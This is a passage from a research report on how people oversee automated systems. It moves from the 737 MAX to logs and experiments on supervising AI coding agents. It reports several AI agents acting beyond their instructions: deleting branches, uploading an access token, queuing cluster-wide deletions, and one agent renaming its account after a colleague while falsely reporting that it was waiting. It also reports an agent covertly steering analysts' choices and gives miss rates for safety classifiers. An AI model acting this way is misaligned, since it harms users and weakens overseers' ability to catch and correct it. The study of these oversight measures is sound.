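The joint review emphasised the difference between test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond, and airline pilots, who expect no failure on an ordinary flight. The panel also criticised how the FAA and Boeing had assessed MCAS. According to Reuters, it found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA did not know enough about the function to assess it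 properly.

### What changed after the crashes

As a first remedy, the FAA ordered better instructions in the flight manual nine days after the Lion Air crash. They covered the effects of a faulty sensor and required pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later. The crew apparently did use the switches, but knowing about the procedure was not enough to save them because the aircraft was already badly out of balance.

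Boeing then redesigned MCAS. FAA (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues it reviewed. The new software compares both sensors and activates only once for each steep-angle event, so pilots no longer have to stop a long series of movements. These changes give more protection than training pilots to respond a few seconds faster.

The US Congress also addressed pilots' response times in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Once the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review, applicants for approval of a new or amended airliner design will have to use realistic assumptions about these times. They will have to support these assumptions with test data, analysis or other technical methods, and take account of the scientific consensus. The Act also calls for evaluations with airline pilots of varying experience,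 so that the results do not depend only on test pilots.

Even realistic tests can be unreliable if the manufacturer influences them. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the company was seeking permission for the aircraft to fly again.

Manufacturers are developing methods of their own. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) recommended measuring response times with representative pilots, in realistic conditions that include surprise. In 2024, GAMA published a method for analysing crew errors. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers which pilots should take part.

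### Measured times and conventional ones

The joint review found no studies to support the FAA's recognition and reaction times, but it found evidence that pilots can take much longer. GAMA's summary of the main findings describes several FAA studies in which private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. It also describes a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

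These studies are strong evidence against using four seconds as a general prediction, but they do not provide a better number for every failure. A pilot may react to a violent roll within two seconds but overlook a slow one for several minutes. According to both GAMA and the joint review, response time depends on the failure, the circumstances, the action required and the pilot. A designer needs a range of response times for each kind of failure, including the times of the slowest crews.

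The half hour allowed for nuclear operators to respond has no better experimental basis than the delays assumed for pilots, but it is safer to get wrong. In the time-budget example, the crew was ready to act 12 minutes after the alarm. If they had taken twice as long, they would still have been ready within the half hour. An airline pilot who takes eight seconds instead of the assumed four may find the aircraft in a much more dangerous position.

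Giving operators more time to act can require larger tanks and more automatic systems. These are expensive, and each automatic system can fail or act when it should not, as MCAS did. Designers cannot give pilots half an hour to deal with a sudden roll. They can instead limit how far an automatic system moves the controls, so that a late response does less harm, or have a second system stop the first without waiting for the pilot.

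## Field records of how people supervise AI agents

Designers of power stations and airliners have to assume in advance how quickly people will respond. A company that runs an AI agent can instead measure how people supervise it, because its software logs each action, approval and interruption. Most published figures are about coding agents and come from the companies that sell them.

### How long an agent runs before it stops

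The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls each such stretch of work a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

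Even rare long turns matter because they take up a disproportionate share of an agent's running time. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long one takes up about 6 percent of the total. A fault that starts at a random moment therefore has about a 6 percent chance of starting in that turn, where it could continue for many minutes before the user regains control.

The length of a turn only approximates the time between checks. A user who approves each command checks several times within a turn, while one who is away may not check until long after it ends. Slow computers can also lengthen turns. Zed, which makes a code editor, saw the 90th-percentile turn length for one Claude model rise from 294 to 425 seconds over three weeks in early 2026, but could not tell whether heavier server load was the cause.

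Counting an agent's actions between prompts avoids the problem of speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Prompts from people who seemed expert in the task set off about 12, compared with five for novices. The data exclude sessions that ran without a person at the keyboard, which make up a substantial share of use and probably include some of the longest intervals.

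Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives figures from outside Anthropic, using data up to about April 2026. It puts the median Claude Code turn at one minute, the 99th percentile at 27 minutes and the 99.9th at 94 minutes. The median is consistent with Anthropic's, because Jellyfish's formula cannot produce a value below one minute. Jellyfish studied its own customers and included time when the agent was idle, so the 94-minute figure does not show that the longest turns had doubled since January. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

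### Approving, interrupting and asking

At the time of the February study, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

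Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the same figures could arise without anyone watching more closely. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions may simply have replaced refusals. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

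Longer turns would have a similar effect. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long as beginners', an increase from 5 to 9 percent means the same number of interruptions per minute of work. Some of the difference may also have existed from the start, if people who distrusted the agent gave up before reaching 750 sessions.

People interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent the user already had enough help, and in another 7 percent the user wanted to do the next step personally. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often people catch mistakes, and it can't be used to determine how many they miss.

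Interviews give some evidence against the idea that people monitor more. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched agents work, and when they did, they only glanced at the progress. They divided jobs into small pieces and relied mainly on reviewing the finished code. Some suspected trouble when a run took unusually long. One found that redirecting an agent mid-task did not work, and preferred to restart it with a better prompt.

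The interviews were few, and the developers were describing 2025 agents from memory. But the interviews show why a user who interrupts an agent may not have been monitoring it continuously. The logs show that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, but not that they watch more. As with the cockpit experiments on complacency, a record of where users were looking would help settle whether they do.

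Claude Code also stops on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before an action. These stops help only with mistakes the agent is uncertain about.

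### What people approve and reject

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent in August. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Anthropic believes many people approve individual commands by reflex.

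A high approval rate is weak evidence of that, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a second AI agent reviews the actions of Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer does not get tired, yet it approves around 99 percent of the actions it sees. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a person who rejects three in 100 could be catching every dangerous one or none. Measuring the detection probability requires knowing which prompts are dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

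Plans also give people more to disagree with, and a user may reject one only because they prefer another design. An agent may also depart from a good plan, but several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done.

Many actions never produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer). Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users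 allowed every command beginning with "python". The 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that remained after these choices.

### Automated review becomes the default

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. In the March version, reading files and editing code inside the project did not need its approval. A fast filter checked other actions, and the classifier reasoned more carefully about those the filter flagged. It saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asked the user to step in.

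In Anthropic's tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be 9 to 30 percent. They also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action.

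On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had already chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless other settings override it.

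Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The 45-second median from the February study is therefore not a reliable description of current use.

OpenAI reports an even larger change. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 (about one in 14) would have required a person's approval under the manual system. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three (about one action in 3,300) led to a question for the user.

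Cursor, which makes another coding tool, cut stops 40 percent by running agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment they need permission to leave. The three companies' figures can't be compared directly, because each company started from a different default and counted a different kind of stop.

Some people now leave agents unattended for hours. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. had worked until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for review. A fault that started at a random moment in that run would have gone unnoticed until the morning check, three and a half hours later on average.

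Agents' faults may start earlier than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs and finds that the median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In the overnight run, that would be about 11:15 p.m., leaving nearly six hours for the agent to build on the mistake. The comparison is rough because the failed runs were mostly short research tasks. The Nuro team also gives its overnight agents goals with a measurable score, and engineers can reject the code in the morning.

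The same engineer goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they are not typical users, but their habits matter when comparing the two modes.

### Harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic compared manually approved sessions with sessions under automated review, using data from May and June 2026. An AI model graded the severity of harmful actions from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for them. A score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those under automated review.

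Nobody assigned these sessions to a mode at random. If users choose manual approval for dangerous work, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if people review well. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Users of the two modes may also differ in skill. Some harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that a standing rule allowed without an approval prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules.

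The sample is also a problem because it includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, from accounts that agreed to share their data. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. At the reported rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones would contain serious harm. Automated review would then have a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall. If the system flagged the same share of sessions in each mode, automated review would still have the lower rate overall.

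A fairer test would assign sessions to the two modes at random and grade a random sample of all the sessions, without telling the grader which mode each one used. The existing figures are a reason to run that test, but they do not show that automated review cut serious harm by more than half.

### Agents in other workplaces

Companies also build their own agents on Anthropic's models. The February study examined about a million actions by such agents, nearly half of them in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the actions, though this is probably an overestimate, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

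*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents. Of these, 86 described systems in regular use or in a pilot phase, in fields including finance, technology and corporate services. Sixty answered a question about how many steps their agents took before a person intervened. In 68 percent of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five.

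These short intervals are mostly deliberate. In 16 of 20 systems the team studied through interviews, the agent followed a workflow its builders had laid out in advance. Some agents could only read information or suggest actions for an expert to carry out. A designer sets the checking interval in such systems, whereas a Claude Code user can lengthen it by changing a setting.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through AI events, an online course and professional networks between July and October 2025. Teams with successful systems may have been more willing to answer, and the figures come from builders' reports rather than logs. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures also predate the spread of automated review in 2026.

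### From harmful action to discovery

Agent logs can record when a harmful action happened, but not necessarily when a person noticed it. Anthropic's published examples from its internal incident log include an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The examples do not give the time of the action or of its discovery, so readers cannot tell how long the harm went unnoticed.

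*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run with a clearer timeline, though it took place in a simulated company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server.

| Point in the run | Event |
|---|---|
| Within about the first 17 actions | The agent renames its own account "Alex Turner", then sends its question to a different colleague |
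| The remaining 81 actions | The agent keeps reporting that it is waiting for a reply |
| 22 minutes | The run ends with no code copied and the account still renamed |
| Human discovery during the run | None |

If the actions were evenly spaced, the agent began waiting after about four minutes. A supervisor who checked every five minutes would have had four chances to see that it was stuck. Stopping it would have saved time but would not have restored the account's name. The supervisor would have discovered the name change only by reading back to the start of the log or by getting an alert when the agent edited an account.

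Automated review can stop some harmful actions before they cause damage. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. According to Anthropic, auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The company presents this as a success for its product but has not published a comparable timeline for a dangerous action that auto mode missed.

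Such a timeline would need to include the first sign of trouble as well as the moment of discovery. In 72 percent of the 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the log might have caught some of these errors earlier. However, the AI model that identified the faults and the evidence did so in hindsight, with the information that the runs had failed.

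## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

Company logs rarely show how many dangerous actions people missed. Experimenters can count the misses because they plant the faults themselves, as psychologists did with dials and meters. Four groups published experiments of this kind with AI agents in 2026. One tested whether people stop a dangerous command before it runs, two tested whether people find mistakes in finished work, and the fourth measured how much time well-placed checks save.

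### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments, a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

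The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval about 12 to 16 percent). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier agreed, which gives the full breakdown of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
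| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Some commands apparently looked harmless to both. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 percent, with the classifier alone, to 89.6 percent. A second check adds little when it is weak and tends to miss the same things as the first.

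Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking through faster.

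Suppose careful testers stop 25 percent of dangerous commands and hasty ones stop 4 percent, however long they have been working. If six in ten of the early group are careful but only one in 20 of the late group, the early group will stop about 17 percent and the late group about 5 percent, even if no one's attention declines. The two groups would have to be very different for this to explain the whole drop, so some of the decline is probably real, and random assignment would show how much.

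The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have thought a destructive command could do little damage in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The testers' experience is also unclear, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article and developers in a chart.

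Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few people would catch nearly all such commands or everyone would catch a small share. If each person had an independent 13.6 percent chance of stopping each command, 25 percent of people would stop at least one of two. If the same people always succeeded, the figure would stay at 13.6 percent. A company deciding whether to train all its reviewers or select the best ones would need to know which is closer to the truth.

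The comparison with the classifier also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment. Its earlier test on ordinary actions suggests that the classifier seldom blocks safe ones, but that test used a different set of commands.

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 11 percent of the planted commands and 17 percent of the real cases in Anthropic's March test. After Anthropic strengthened it against synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7 percent of those. In most of the March misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR"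 (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some overreach when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

A clearly dangerous command planted in someone else's project probably raises this difficulty less often. Real users also know what they meant, an advantage over a classifier that they lose when the project isn't their own. The 89 percent may therefore overstate the classifier's performance, and the 13.6 percent may understate what attentive users can do with their own work.

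Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It designed the comparison and has not released the commands or the individual results. The gap between auto mode and human approval is so large that moderate bias could not reverse it, but it is unknown how much the gap would shrink for experienced engineers working on systems they care about. The software developer Simon Willison found it entirely believable that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

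### Why people approve

The misses may be due to inattention, or to permission prompts that don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, so being more alert would not have made the user much safer. For instance, a prompt might show a routine-looking instruction to run a script but not what was in the script.

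People may also approve for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It warns tool makers against treating a long run of approvals as evidence that the user would want the same decision automated.

Some developers watch an agent's output and interrupt it when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that these developers review the agent's approval requests less closely. They might notice a bad command just after approving it, though Anthropic's experiment would have counted the approval as a miss. Interrupting at that point helps if the damage builds up gradually, but it is too late if the command has deleted a database.

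### Code that looks fine

A reviewer of finished code has more time than someone answering a prompt, and can test the work as well as read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people use that time and the chance to test. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' bills or merging overlapping class times.

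The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an obvious defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. Solutions had to pass the checks before participants could submit them, but the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

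In the billing task, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. A participant could find it by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects in each round.

| Step reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
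|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 92% | 91% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it by this route | 25% | 49% |
| Fixed it by any route | 28% | 51% |

Nearly everyone checked in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks and better interpretation. In five of the 71 attempts, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the older models' terms, the number of checks hardly changed, but the detection probability rose.

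The first-round figure of 28 percent is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because by the second round participants had seen which of their solutions had failed. One participant said this made them suspect a trap in the questions and check more thoroughly.

The programmers' confidence barely predicted whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect in place (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the first-round results did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

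Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on the same five-point scale they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough. Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

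Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but it lets the agent influence the person's judgement of its work. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers had 50 analysts evaluate a fictional farming programme with an agent. At each of four decisions, the agent secretly favoured one of two reasonable methods, chosen at random. The analysts followed its preference 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had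 no influence. Following the agent was not an error, since both methods were reasonable, but the result suggests that a reviewer who discusses the work with the agent is not a fully independent check.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure revives people's attention but that a single success may undo this.

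This would be an important finding for anyone supervising an agent that is usually right, but the evidence for it is thin. The 11 attempts came from only six people, and the 24 from 12 people. Even if every attempt is treated as independent, the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from almost 0 to 41 percent for the 11 attempts and from 29 to 71 percent for the 24. The team's own test, which allowed for repeated attempts by the same person, gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

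Participants who had not yet encountered a visible failure in that round fixed 39 percent of silent defects. If a failure made people more attentive only briefly, performance after one correct task should have returned to about that level, but it fell far below. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people especially trusting, but the six people may have been weaker at finding defects. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not a visible failure had occurred earlier in the round.

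The results also depended heavily on the particular defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 noticed that the program for merging class times wrongly joined classes that ran back to back. A different set of six tasks could have produced a much higher or lower average. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had seemed important.

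### Showing people what the agent did

If people miss mistakes because they look in the wrong place, a better display might direct them to the right one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and records its work as a long list of actions, explanations and screenshots.

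The first study showed how people used the existing list. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the correct answer. Many found the list long and repetitive, and several looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd.

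In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary, with the full list still available.

| Summary | What it emphasised | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The sequence of actions | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

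Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can hide a mistake in one of them, which may be why the flowchart did worst. But each summary came with different tasks, which could account for some of the difference. People also spent longer with the specification, and the extra time could have helped them as much as its content did.

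For the final study, the team combined the specification with the full list. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new display and 72.9 percent with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published breakdown implies that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came entirely from the correct answers, two of which participants wrongly rejected with the old display.

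The new display may have made people faster. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the old display, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, as one would expect with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

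The symbols might explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent falsely claimed it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A display like this helps people check what the agent reported, but can mislead them when the report is wrong, as the panel light did at Three Mile Island. Participants could also search the web freely, and many did the task themselves. That may have hidden a benefit that would appear with less time to check.

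### Choosing when to check

A user can also look at an agent's work while it is still running. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should stop and ask for this. They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking a trip, and saw most of them follow the same cycle when something went wrong:

1. Confirm: the user compares the result with what they wanted.
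2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

A user who checks an agent's work only at the end may have to search many steps for a mistake, and the agent may then have to repeat many of them. Checking more often reduces both, but each check takes time. Sheridan's and Duncan's models have the same trade-off, measured in hours instead of agent steps.

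Suppose the user has confirmed every step up to i, and the next check will come after step j. Let V(i) be the expected time still to come from step i under the best schedule. Choosing j as the next check gives an expected time of

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time to confirm, and P is the probability that all the steps since i are right. Q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. In that case, the user spends D(m) inspecting the steps up to m, the agent spends R(m) repeating steps m to j, and the work continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) for any choice of j. After the final check nothing remains, so the calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards. It leaves out the time for explaining a correction, because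 every mistake needs one whenever the user finds it.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task. The agent has a 70 percent chance of getting each of the first two steps right, a 90 percent chance on the third and an 85 percent chance on each of the last two. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and repeating a step each take one unit of time.

If the first check comes after step 2, it costs one unit and finds both steps right 49 percent of the time. There is a 30 percent chance that step 1 is wrong, in which case the user inspects one step and the agent repeats two. There is a 21 percent chance that the first mistake is in step 2, so the user inspects two steps and the agent repeats one. Either mistake costs three units, but the second leaves step 1 confirmed. Working backwards from the end gives V(2) = 3.2 and V(1) = 5.5, so

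V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.2 + 0.30 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.5).

V(0) appears on both sides because a mistake in step 1 sends the work back to the start. Solving for it gives about 7.5 units. No other first check does better, and after step 2 the best plan is to run the remaining three steps before checking again.

| Checks | Expected time, beyond the agent's first run |
|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 |
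| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 |

The two unreliable steps get a check to themselves, and the three more reliable steps share one. In a longer simulated task, the method also placed checks closer together around a group of error-prone steps. But when all the steps were equally reliable, choosing the right number of checks and placing them at random did almost as well as the calculated schedule.

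### Testing the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person supervised every task once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The agent made the same kind of mistake at the same point both times.

With the model's schedule, people took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, or 13.54 percent less. They spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing and waiting for the agent to repeat steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77 percent disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

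Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle. They increased it by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the final check would have caught the mistake soon enough anyway.

All six trials in the comparison contained a mistake, and each participant did only one other trial, which had none. The 13.54 percent saving therefore applies to runs with a mistake. Suppose the extra checks save 36 seconds on a run with a mistake and waste 20 seconds on a run without one. They would save time on average only if more than about 36 percent of runs contained a mistake.

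Zhou and colleagues assumed that each step an agent took had an 87.5 to 93 percent chance of success, which was consistent with benchmarks on which agents completed about 30 percent of tasks. With such agents, far more than 36 percent of tasks would go wrong. These figures are out of date because current agents make far fewer mistakes per step.

In the paper's own simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule checks almost every step when per-step accuracy is 70 percent or less. At 99 percent, only the final check remains. A rough formula shows why, and what would happen on longer tasks. If every step has the same small chance e of a mistake, confirming takes c seconds, and inspecting and repeating a step take d and r, the best number of steps between checks is about

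√(2c / (e(d + r))).

This has the same form as the simplified version of Sheridan's rule. The table uses the simulation's times of 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect and 10 to repeat.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 16 steps without a mistake | Best number of steps between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 22% | About 4 |
| 99% | 85% | About 12 |
| 99.9% | 98% | About 39 |

The number of checks needed scales with the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes needs checking about a third as often. The agent at 99 percent needs only one check partly because the task is short. On a 300-step task, the same agent would be worth checking about 25 times if the only aim were to save time.

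Saving time is often not the only aim, but the model treats a deleted file and a misplaced item in a shopping basket as equally serious if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding consequences other than lost time to the formula and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. An irreversible step would then get its own check even if the time-saving schedule had no check nearby.

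### Stopping an action, finding a defect and saving time

The four experiments measured different things, so their results do not belong on a single scale.

| Experiment | What people had to do | How often there was something to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop a command before it ran | One prompt in each session | 14% stopped |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Find and fix a defect that passed the checks | One task in three | 28% fixed, then 51% |
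| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Judge whether an answer was right | Every second answer | 54% of wrong answers caught with either display |
| Zhou and colleagues | Get a task done correctly | Six runs in seven | 14% less time |

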